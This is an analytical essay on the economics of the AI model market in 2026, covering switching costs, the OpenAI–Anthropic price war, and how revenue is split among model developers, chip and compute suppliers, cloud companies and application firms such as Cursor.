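Customers who switch developers also lose the large discount on text that a model has recently read, since the new model has to read everything again at full price. This will rarely stop anyone from switching. OpenRouter's average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens. At the prices of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from September, reading that much costs about 17 cents the first time and 2 cents each time after that. The memory that an assistant builds up over months about a person or a company is harder to replace.

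Large companies also have to approve a supplier's security and its handling of data. This usually favours their existing supplier, but it can drive customers away. When Anthropic said it would keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, the software company Retool decided not to use the model, because nearly all its contracts promise to delete customers' data. Anthropic later tried to solve the problem by giving some customers control over the stored data.

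A company that already pays for Google's office software may get Gemini bundled with it, so another developer's model has to be good enough to justify a separate bill. A manager who isn't sure how to compare models may choose a familiar brand, and loses little by doing so if the models are nearly equal.

Many buyers are trying not to become dependent on a single developer. Axios reported in spring 2026 that corporate technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model, and that several Wall Street banks wanted to offer their staff more than one.

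### What do customers actually do?

Economists have begun to test these arguments with OpenRouter's data. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined how other models' traffic changed when a new one came out in early 2025. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became very popular without clearly reducing use of its rivals, so it seems to have brought in new use.

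Benchmark scores and price don't fully explain which model customers choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained the most used model in both coding apps that Fradkin studied after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Gemini cost $1.25 per million input tokens and scored 73 percent, while Claude cost $3 and scored 60 percent. Fradkin suggests that customers may have valued qualities the tests didn't measure, liked the brand or used tools that worked especially well with Claude.

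Some customers may prefer Claude and others Gemini, even at equal prices. The gap in the pricing formula then varies by customer, so a developer can be behind on average and still charge extra to the customers who prefer its model. Fradkin's evidence is only suggestive, because he looked at three releases over three months, and other events could have affected traffic then.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues followed this with a larger study that added data from Microsoft's cloud. They estimated that when a provider cut its price for a model by 1 percent, customers bought slightly more than 1 percent more tokens from it, so spending hardly changed. If the increase were 1.1 percent and the same relationship held for large cuts, customers would buy almost six times as many tokens after an 80 percent price cut, but revenue would rise by only 17 percent. The developer would need almost six times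 as much computing power unless it had also become more efficient.

This estimate comes from small daily price differences between companies that sell the same model. Some of the extra sales would have come from those competitors, so total use probably responds less to price than this in the short run. It might respond more over a longer period, because companies need time to build new products around cheaper AI.

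Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same measured ability, yet handled only a quarter to just under half of the tokens on OpenRouter during 2025. Customers were evidently paying for something the benchmarks did not measure. That may have been privacy, support or reputation, or it may have been real ability, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

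In the Microsoft data, more than half of companies used only one model in any given month. Most of the others concentrated over 90 percent of their use on a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing up the work. Fradkin found that popular apps each used many models, but such apps often let their users choose the model, so each person may still stick to one.

Heavy users, by contrast, were using many models by 2026. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* reports that in April, high-volume work on its gateway used more than 30 different models on average. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, and found that 78 percent used OpenAI's models in their products or operations and 44 percent used Anthropic's. At least 22 percent must therefore have used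 both. A company that already has accounts with both can move work between them much faster than one that has to find, test and approve a new supplier.

### The price war of 2026

Until 2026, developers of closed models rarely changed a price after launch. In Demirer and colleagues' data, a closed model's price had about a 2 percent chance of changing in a given week. Developers competed mainly by releasing better models at similar prices.

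In June 2026, OpenAI was reportedly considering steep price cuts to regain business customers from Anthropic (Bonggolto, 2026, *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude*). By mid-July, it was considering a 75 percent cut for its flagship, according to *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026). But the first big cut, announced on 30 July, was 80 percent off its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The mid-range Terra would cost 20 percent less (OpenAI, 2026, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). The price of Sol, the top model in the family, didn't change until August.

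Woolf's timeline lists launch prices and price cuts from late June to the end of September. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and "cached input" is text that the model has recently processed.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
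| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, after cut | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

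Anthropic and OpenAI released their new models on 22 September within hours of each other. Within three months, the input price of OpenAI's Sol models had fallen by 60 percent and that of its Luna models by 90 percent.

The price of cached input matters a lot for agents because they reread their earlier work at every step. Fable 5.1 cost the same as June's Fable 5 except for cached input, which fell from $1 to $0.25. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75 percent cheaper for coding agents, but that would require cached input to make up nearly the whole bill. If 94 percent of tokens are cached input, 5 percent are new input and 1 percent are output, the bill falls by 36 percent.

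Both companies said they were passing on lower running costs. OpenAI reported that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had cut the cost of running the model by 20 percent and made it more than 15 percent more efficient at generating text. Those gains are much smaller than the 80 percent price cut, though OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements. Competition probably explains much of the rest, since Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. Some sellers may even have charged less than their costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) judges that the market's lowest prices don't cover the cost of running the models.

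Customers responded quickly by shifting a larger share of their spending to OpenAI. Among about 120,000 businesses that used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of their combined spending fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, according to an October Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng. In mid-September, Ramp's 70,000 business customers spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time since December, but Anthropic was slightly ahead again by the end of that week.

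Retool's chief executive called GPT-5.6 a major reason for his company's move to OpenAI, and he estimates that Retool's costs are about 20 percent lower there. The head of the sales-software company Reevo was also moving work to OpenAI, to save money and depend less on one supplier, but said his preference could change again.

These figures don't agree with every measure of market share. Pejic puts Anthropic at 55 percent in late November, nearly double OpenAI's share, while an earlier a16z survey gave OpenAI about 56 percent of spending. Many of OpenRouter's and Ramp's customers are young technology companies, whereas a16z surveyed large companies. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service designed for switching, so their behaviour shows how fast shares can move when switching is easy but probably overstates how fast they move in the whole market.

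Open-weight models gained even more use, but much less money. On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1 percent. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August, open-weight models processed 56 percent of the gateway's tokens for 14 percent of its spending. The average closed-model token therefore cost nearly eight times as much as the average open-weight one. This supports Garicano and Saa-Requejo's view that customers will move work to cheaper models, but many customers still paid much more for closed ones.

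### Can prices fall while the leader's income rises?

The price of a fixed level of ability can fall quickly without reducing what the leader earns. Suppose that this year the leader's model does work worth $10 on a task and the rival's model does work worth $9. The leader charges $2 a task, and running the model costs it $1. A year later, the leader's new model does work worth $20 and the rival's new model does work worth $19. Last year's $10 quality now sells for about its cost of $1, half the old price, but the leader still charges $2 for its newest model and earns $1 a task.

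Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level over two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly stable during 2025, because they kept moving to better models.

The same thing happened much faster in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5's input and output prices were 60 percent lower than those Anthropic had set for Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 26 days before at five times the price. Meanwhile, the price of the top models had risen. Fable 5.1 and Astra each cost $50 per million output tokens, twice the spring price of Claude Opus 4.6.

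The leader can earn a lot, but it has to keep opening new gaps over its rivals. If it earns $1 a task on 100 million tasks a week, a seven-week lead brings in $700 million and a three-week lead brings in $300 million. A longer lead therefore earns more even if the gap in capability is no larger. This example assumes the income stops when a rival catches up, although switching costs and customers' preferences would keep some of it coming in.

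A developer can also earn more by selling more. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that between early January and late November, the average price of a paid token fell by 84 percent, the number of paid tokens rose 52-fold and spending rose 8.4-fold. The average price fell partly because customers moved to cheaper models, but nearly three-quarters of the money still went to closed models.

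Lower prices alone probably didn't cause that growth. At the price elasticity of 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, an 84 percent fall in price would have raised use about 7.5-fold, not 52-fold. The rest would have to come from better models, the spread of agents and new customers. Vercel's figures also suggest that price wasn't the main cause. In May, its customers paid almost 20 percent more per token than in April and still used 20 percent more tokens. In July, the average price per token fell 13.6 percent and spending rose 37 percent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

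*Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) presents this growth as good news for the whole industry, citing Citadel Securities' analysis that lower prices are raising total spending. But Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Fortune that the price war was reducing developers' ability to profit, and that optimistic investors wrongly assume a model that provides more value will cost more. His objection fits the pricing formula, in which more value raises the price only if rivals can't provide it too. There are also signs that spending growth is weakening. OpenRouter found that since early October, weekly spending had not kept up with token use, possibly because businesses had started managing their AI costs more carefully.

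The formula doesn't easily explain why Fable 5.1 and Astra, two models of similar ability, both cost $10 and $50. If customers saw no difference between them, each company should have undercut the other until the price was close to cost. Customers may have had real preferences between the two, or each company may have expected the other to match any cut immediately. Limited computing power is another likely reason. In the spring, demand for Claude Code was so high that Anthropic had frequent outages. A developer that can't serve more customers gains little by cutting its price, which lets its rival keep charging more too.

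## How much goes to the suppliers of chips and computing power?

A shortage of computing power can hold model prices up, but developers don't necessarily keep the extra money, because they bid against one another for chips and data centres. If supply grows slowly, the price of computing power can rise until developers spend most of what they earn on it.

Suppose cloud companies have 100 megawatts of computing power to rent out, and each megawatt costs them $12 million a year to provide. Developer A could earn $50 million a year from a megawatt, developer B $45 million, and anyone else only $15 million. A and B could each use all 100 megawatts. B will bid up to $45 million per megawatt, so A has to pay about that much to win. If there were 300 megawatts for rent, A and B could have 100 each, and the last 100 would go to customers who can't pay more than $15 million per megawatt. The price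 would then fall to about $15 million for everyone.

| Megawatts for rent | Yearly price per megawatt | Cloud company keeps | Developer A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $45 million | $33 million | $5 million |
| 300 | $15 million | $3 million | $35 million |

Suppose developer A can earn $50 million from a megawatt of computing power and developer B can earn $45 million. When supply is short, B will bid up to $45 million, so A has to pay that much and keeps only $5 million. If B could earn only $20 million, A would pay $20 million and keep $30 million. A close rival therefore reduces a developer's profit in two ways, by limiting what it can charge customers and by bidding up the price of computing power.

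A sensible bidder bases its bid on what one more megawatt would earn. Demirer and colleagues found that spending hardly changes when prices fall, so if a developer has to cut its prices to sell more, an extra megawatt can earn far less than the average. But in spring 2026 Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so an extra megawatt would probably have earned close to the average.

### Why don't suppliers always charge that much?

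Many prices date from before the shortage. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dylan Patel said that a typical cloud company has to find a customer before it builds. It takes the customer's signed commitment to lenders, borrows against it and then buys the chips. The customer can shop around before signing, so the cloud company gets a reasonable profit but not a share of what the computing power later earns.

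Patel therefore expected most computing power to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. He thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue could reach $70 million or $80 million per megawatt by then. Long contracts only postpone the effect of bidding, though, because a developer that wants to grow has to buy more computing power at the current price.

Some suppliers also choose to charge less than their customers would pay. Patel suggested, half joking, that anyone who could get ASML to sell them one of its most advanced chipmaking machines for $400 million should buy it and resell it later for more than $1 billion. If he is right about the resale price, ASML's customers get more than half of the machine's value.

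Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that Nvidia and TSMC show this restraint and ration their products because they want AI use to spread, so they can collect more revenue later. A chipmaker may also worry that a very high price would push its largest customers to design their own chips.

### The bottleneck in chips and memory

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's second thesis is that AI's most important suppliers are few and powerful, and are likely to remain so. They cite a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI chips' share of output from N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes, would rise from 9 percent in 2025 to 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. After that, AI companies could gain little more N3 capacity by outbidding phone makers, so TSMC would have to build more.

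Memory is similar, since SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites a forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. It also reports that rents for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chips had begun to rise sharply after years of falling. Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so rising rents are good evidence of a shortage.

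Newcomers can't easily bypass these suppliers. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo think a new entrant couldn't get comparable ones in a reasonable time.

However, they also say that computing power is worth dramatically more to its buyers than the contract price, which weakens their claim that the profits from scarcity are going to TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia. If a cloud company pays $30,000 for a chip that is worth $50,000 to it, the cloud company gets the other $20,000. Rationing at a low price benefits whoever holds the contract. The suppliers can be very profitable and still charge much less than their position would allow.

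The shortage lasts because each supplier has to wait for its own suppliers. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that about $6 billion of factory investment could produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year. At $50 million per megawatt, a gigawatt serving customers would bring in $50 billion a year, which is a strong reason to build factories quickly. Dylan Patel agreed that factories would expand, but said that companies far up the supply chain had been slow to believe in the demand. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in ASML's machines, had only recently accepted that it would need to make enough mirrors for about 100 machines a year by 2030.

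### How do Nvidia's and the developers' accounts compare?

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its net profit, after taxes and all other costs, was 56% of revenue. Its operating profit, before taxes and financial items, was more than four times Anthropic's revenue.

| Latest quarter, in billions of dollars | Nvidia | Anthropic | OpenAI |
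|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 17.0 | about 10 |
| Operating profit or loss | +77.5 | −0.6 | −13.5 |
| Net profit or loss | +65.3 | −23.3 | not public |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Nvidia gets the full price when it sells a chip, but the chip then works for years, so much of the AI revenue it helps earn comes later. Nvidia also sells to nearly everyone, including companies that use AI to improve their own advertising or search. Nvidia still clearly makes far more money than the developers.

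### Why did Anthropic lose money?

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, above the $559 million it had told investors to expect. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, even though its revenue rose by 47 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals.

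Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58 cents of every dollar of revenue, compared with 48 cents in the second quarter. About $5 billion of that went on the more expensive short-term supply. If Anthropic paid twice its long-term price for this supply, the extra cost was about $2.5 billion, more than four times its operating loss.

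From the second quarter to the third, Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion and its spending on computing power grew by about $4.3 billion, so suppliers received an amount equal to almost 80 percent of the new revenue. Lower model prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million over the same period. In that quarter at least, the cost of computing power reduced its margins much more than the price war did.

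The operating loss also includes a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic paid no cash for this in the quarter, and without the charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. With stock-based pay also excluded, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent. So suppliers took a larger share of Anthropic's income, but not all of it.

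Nearly all of the $23.3 billion net loss comes instead from convertible notes that Anthropic had issued to raise money. These are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender can exchange a $1 billion note for 10 million shares. If the shares rise from $100 to $150 each, the note is worth $1.5 billion, and the company has to record the extra $500 million as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. Its other shareholders do bear a cost, because the lender will own part of a company that has become more valuable.

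Changes of this kind, on notes and similar instruments, made up $21.9 billion of the net loss. Mowshowitz gives the same explanation for the loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year. According to Sacra, Anthropic's everyday business brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used during the first nine months of 2026. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the net loss about how much Anthropic's suppliers charge.

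### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's losses come much more from its ordinary business. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) calculates the $10.9 billion from margin figures in the Wall Street Journal. An adjusted loss leaves out some costs, often including stock-based pay. The full operating loss was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

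OpenAI's adjusted loss had been $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). It fell from about 150 percent of revenue to 109 percent. But at the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue (roughly its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20 percent below its target. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts OpenAI's cash use this year at $45 billion, 80 percent more than the company expected in January.

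Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examines an OpenAI income statement with $34 billion of total costs. Close to half of that, including about 81 percent of the direct cost of serving customers, went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

### What does a megawatt cost, and what does it earn?

Company accounts mix the cost of serving customers with the cost of research. Dylan Patel's figures separate them better, but they are an analyst's estimates, and his firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to the industry he describes. He can also be too optimistic about developers. In August he said OpenAI might start making a profit in the third quarter.

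By his figures, a megawatt of computing capacity usually cost $10 million to $15 million a year and could earn Anthropic up to $50 million if used to serve customers. SpaceX then sold capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. The table assumes that a megawatt ordinarily costs $12.5 million and earns $50 million.

| Price the developer pays | Supplier receives | Developer has left | Supplier's share |
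|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | $12.5 million | $37.5 million | 25% |
| SpaceX, low price | $25 million | $25 million | 50% |
| SpaceX, high price | $40 million | $10 million | 80% |

Anthropic isn't hugely profitable, even with $37.5 million left from each $50 million, because most of its computing power doesn't serve customers. Patel estimated that developers used about 40 percent of their computing power to answer requests, 50 percent for research and 10 percent to train the models they release. For each megawatt that earns money, a developer therefore has to pay for another 1.5 megawatts that don't. At the ordinary price, all 2.5 megawatts cost about $31 million, or 62 percent of the $50 million. The share in Anthropic's accounts is 58 percent, so Patel's estimates look about right.

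Most of the suppliers' share comes from developers choosing to spend their margins on more computing power. Developers could keep more of the money by doing less research, but each fears it would then fall behind.

Revenue per megawatt also limits how high developers can bid for computing power. If a developer needs 2.5 megawatts for every $50 million of revenue, it can pay at most $20 million per megawatt on average, and that would leave nothing to pay researchers. It can afford SpaceX's prices for some extra capacity used directly to serve customers, but not for all the capacity it uses.

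### From chipmakers to developers and partly back

Chipmakers and their suppliers were the first to profit from the AI boom. According to Patel, OpenAI lost money on each GPT-4 request it ran on Nvidia's chips, even before counting research costs. As recently as mid-2025, he said, hardware companies were earning high margins while nearly everyone else lost money. Investors were covering the developers' losses, so part of the suppliers' profits came from investors rather than from AI's customers.

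During 2026, better models let developers earn several times what they spent on computing power. Earlier contracts held that cost down, so developers at first kept most of the gain. Anthropic's second-quarter profit fits this account.

SpaceX then took some of that gain back. It had built data centres with its own money, without signing a customer first, so it had capacity ready for developers when the shortage came. Patel estimated that at $40 million per megawatt, SpaceX would recover what it had spent on the computers in about a year. inter.capital, an investment site, reports that SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is worth up to $45 billion and that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore stop paying the high price fairly soon if it found cheaper capacity, and its own long-term data centre projects are meant to provide some.

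SpaceX had computing power to sell when few others did, but it isn't a monopolist like ASML. Patel thought Meta could do the same, since it can also afford to build first and decide later whether to use the computing power itself or rent it out.

Higher prices then spread up the supply chain, though Patel said the memory makers were raising theirs very quickly and TSMC very slowly. The memory makers earned almost nothing from AI in 2023, but by August 2026 they were capturing much more value than TSMC. TSMC may be just as hard to replace, but it captures less because it chooses to charge less.

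Suppliers' prices have also begun to affect Nvidia. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On its expected revenue of $130 billion, that means about $4 billion less gross profit than at the old margin. Some of this may not go to suppliers, since a new generation of chips can be expensive to make at first. But *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its next financial year. If Nvidia raises its prices, the cloud companies will have to decide how much of the increase to pass on to developers.

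Nvidia can protect itself by ordering early. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. By August, $160 billion of its commitments were for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. These orders make it harder for other chip designers to get memory and factory time. They would also be very expensive for Nvidia if demand fell.

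Some suppliers have gained little from the shortage. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, borrowed heavily to buy them. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that in October the yields on some of its bonds rose above 15 percent as investors worried about interest rates. CoreWeave had already contracted out most of its capacity, so it couldn't simply raise its prices to cover more expensive borrowing.

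### Cloud companies as suppliers, owners and competitors

Amazon earns money from Anthropic by renting it computing power and by selling access to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. SemiAnalysis explains that Bedrock customers pay for Claude on their Amazon bill, although Anthropic is formally the seller. The two companies share the revenue. Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic and develops its own competing models.

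A supplier can gain more from its shares in an AI developer than from selling it computing power, at least on paper. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Amazon's accounts, reports that Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing power over ten years, an average of just over $10 billion a year. Some of the money Amazon invests in Anthropic comes back to it. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Amazon contributed $5 billion to Anthropic's funding round in the spring, and Anthropic can spend such money on Amazon's data centres.

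Owning part of a customer gives a supplier only a weak reason not to overcharge it. If a cloud company owned 10 percent of a developer and charged it an extra $1 billion, the cloud company would gain $1 billion as a supplier and lose about $100 million as a shareholder. A stronger reason is that a developer with less money would buy less computing power later. The shares also don't necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

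Google is in a similar position. It owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with chips and competes with it through Gemini. In October it launched an agent that chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job, based on quality and cost. Google keeps the customer whichever model the agent picks, and when it picks Claude, Anthropic may pay part of what it earns back to Google for computing power. A cloud company like this doesn't need to know which developer will win, but it can still lose if the developers' income stops growing, because they would then need fewer data centres.

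### Can developers avoid Nvidia by using other chips?

An alternative chip limits what Nvidia can charge, just as a rival model limits what a leading developer can charge. Google has its TPUs and Amazon has its Trainium chips, and Anthropic uses both alongside Nvidia's. OpenAI has begun to deploy its own chips. Microsoft plans to introduce its Maia 300 in 2027 and says the chip will produce 40 percent more tokens per megawatt than leading systems built on graphics chips, the type Nvidia sells. If that claim holds up, the Maia 300 would be especially useful where electricity is scarce. Patience expects it to make Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia.

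Nvidia's margins suggest that these alternatives have not yet forced it to cut prices much. Customers have written a lot of software for its chips, and switching a data centre to different chips is harder than switching AI models. The shortage also protects Nvidia, because a developer that needs computing power immediately will take whatever chips it can get.

If the alternatives succeed, developers won't keep all of the savings. Anthropic's agreement for 5 gigawatts of TPUs, for example, is with Google and Broadcom, which helps Google design them, and both will want a profit. Even a developer that designs its own chip needs a factory to make it and memory to go with it, so its order would add to the demand for TSMC's factories and for memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

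## What do application companies and users keep?

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

Nordhaus worked from national statistics because he couldn't observe what each invention was worth. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as profit or pass it on to customers by cutting its price. If innovators kept most of their gains, profits across the economy should have risen far above the normal return on capital as productivity grew, and they didn't. Nordhaus judged that innovators keep about 7 percent of the gains at first, and that this share shrinks by about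 20 percent a year as others copy them. After five years, an innovator would keep just over 2 cents of each dollar of gains.

His method assumes that productivity growth comes from innovation and that official prices capture what customers gain. It also produces a single average for everything from patented drugs to office routines that nobody tried to protect. It counts staff pay as a cost, so the 2.2 percent excludes a star researcher's salary.

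Nvidia, AI's main chip supplier, probably keeps a much larger share of the value it creates than that 2.2 percent average. If its latest quarterly profit of $65.3 billion were 2.2 percent of the value its chips created, the chips it sold that quarter would have to create about $3 trillion of value over their lifetime, roughly a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year.

### When does the inventor lose out?

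In 1986 the economist David Teece tried to explain why imitators, customers and suppliers often earn more from an invention than its inventor does. He argued that who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who owns the complementary assets. Complementary assets are the other things a company needs to turn an invention into a successful product, such as factories, distribution or customer data.

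Teece's *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* describes how the drinks company Royal Crown sold a diet cola before Coca-Cola and Pepsi did. The idea was easy to copy, and the two larger companies already had the bottlers, shelf space and advertising to sell it. But an inventor can stay ahead by continuing to improve its product, even if others can copy the old version. Intel invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than 30 years later (Teece 2018, *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*).

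Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel argue in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* that the combination of protection from copying and ownership of complementary assets is critical. Easy copying does less harm to a company that controls distribution.

Teece's conditions only partly hold for AI models:

- **Copying:** A developer can keep its model's weights secret, but this is weak protection when rivals catch up within months.
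- **Standard design:** Leading language models share the same basic design, so customers can often replace one with another. There is less agreement on how to build the agents and tools around them.
- **Complementary assets:** Companies that use AI hold most of the private data about their own work, and Google and Microsoft already supply many of them with office software. But OpenAI built its own large audience with ChatGPT, so some developers own important assets too.

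Teece wrote in 2018 that pioneers of technologies with uses across the economy typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value, and that AI might become one of these technologies. He also expected the best machine-learning businesses to be specific to one firm, because a narrowly focused algorithm would learn faster. Large general models have since done better than that prediction suggests, which helps developers because they can sell one model to many industries.

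### Is intelligence the scarce input?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's third thesis is that, in most work, organisational obstacles hold AI back more than a lack of intelligence does. An organisation has to redesign the work, give someone the authority to change it, supply private data and overcome resistance. They argue that upgrading from a six-month-old model to the newest one adds little compared with any of these. Companies that use AI well should therefore gain more than companies that build it.

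Their example is a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and find suspicious ones. But the authority has to legally justify each decision against a taxpayer, who can appeal. A better model might find more cases, but it wouldn't remove the legal work.

They also cite hospital records, which the United States spent $27 billion digitising from 2009. More than a decade later, doctors were still spending about half their day on the records and only a quarter with patients. This is good evidence that buying technology is easier than using it well, but weaker evidence about who profits, because it doesn't show that the hospitals that managed the change best made more money.

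Coding is the clearest exception, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that it may be one. A better model can be worth more almost immediately because the work is already on a computer, programmers can start using a new model the same day, and automatic tests can catch many mistakes. They reply that coding is only a small part of the economy. However, it makes up a much larger share of what businesses currently spend on AI models.

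Even in coding, a better model doesn't remove every other limit. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck. And if model quality does matter most, a developer with close rivals may still not keep the money. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, a maker of HR software, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that OpenAI's share later rose to just over half as it undercut Anthropic on price.

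The third thesis could also become less true as models improve. An agent that can use a company's old software and read its badly organised files needs less preparation than a chatbot does. Reorganising a department would still require someone with authority over it, but a better model might reduce how much reorganising is needed.

### Cursor and its supplier

Application companies benefit when developers compete. They can buy whichever model is best or cheapest for each task, and they can adapt an open-weight model if developers charge too much. Their position is much weaker when their customers want a particular model, because its developer can raise the price or sell a competing application.

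Anysphere launched the coding tool Cursor in 2023 as an improved version of Microsoft's open-source code editor, and relied heavily on Anthropic's models. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese profile of the company by 鲍, quotes an employee as saying that Cursor had at one point supplied 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. That figure is an insider's recollection, but Anthropic clearly depended on Cursor as well.

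Cursor grew very quickly while selling at a loss. The Information reports that its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.7 billion by spring 2026. But its gross margin in the quarter ending in January was minus 23 percent, meaning it spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. Software services normally have gross margins of 70 to 80 percent, according to Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and their investors.

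Much of the problem was how Cursor charged individual programmers. Individual subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, but Cursor pays for every request it sends to another company's model. Its business plans have better margins because they charge for use as well as per employee. Sacra estimates that Cursor's overall gross margin had become slightly positive by April 2026, although individual accounts still lost money.

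Gross margins are difficult to compare between application companies because some start-ups record part of their spending on models as marketing. This raises their gross margin without changing their overall loss. A company that has $100 of revenue and spends $90 on models has a gross margin of 10 percent, but if it records $30 of that spending as marketing, its gross margin becomes 40 percent.

Anthropic also became Cursor's competitor. Before it released Claude Code, its executives reportedly told Cursor's managers that the product was more of a research project than a major business. 鲍 writes that by February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Some programmers said on social media that they were cancelling Cursor and switching to Claude Code.

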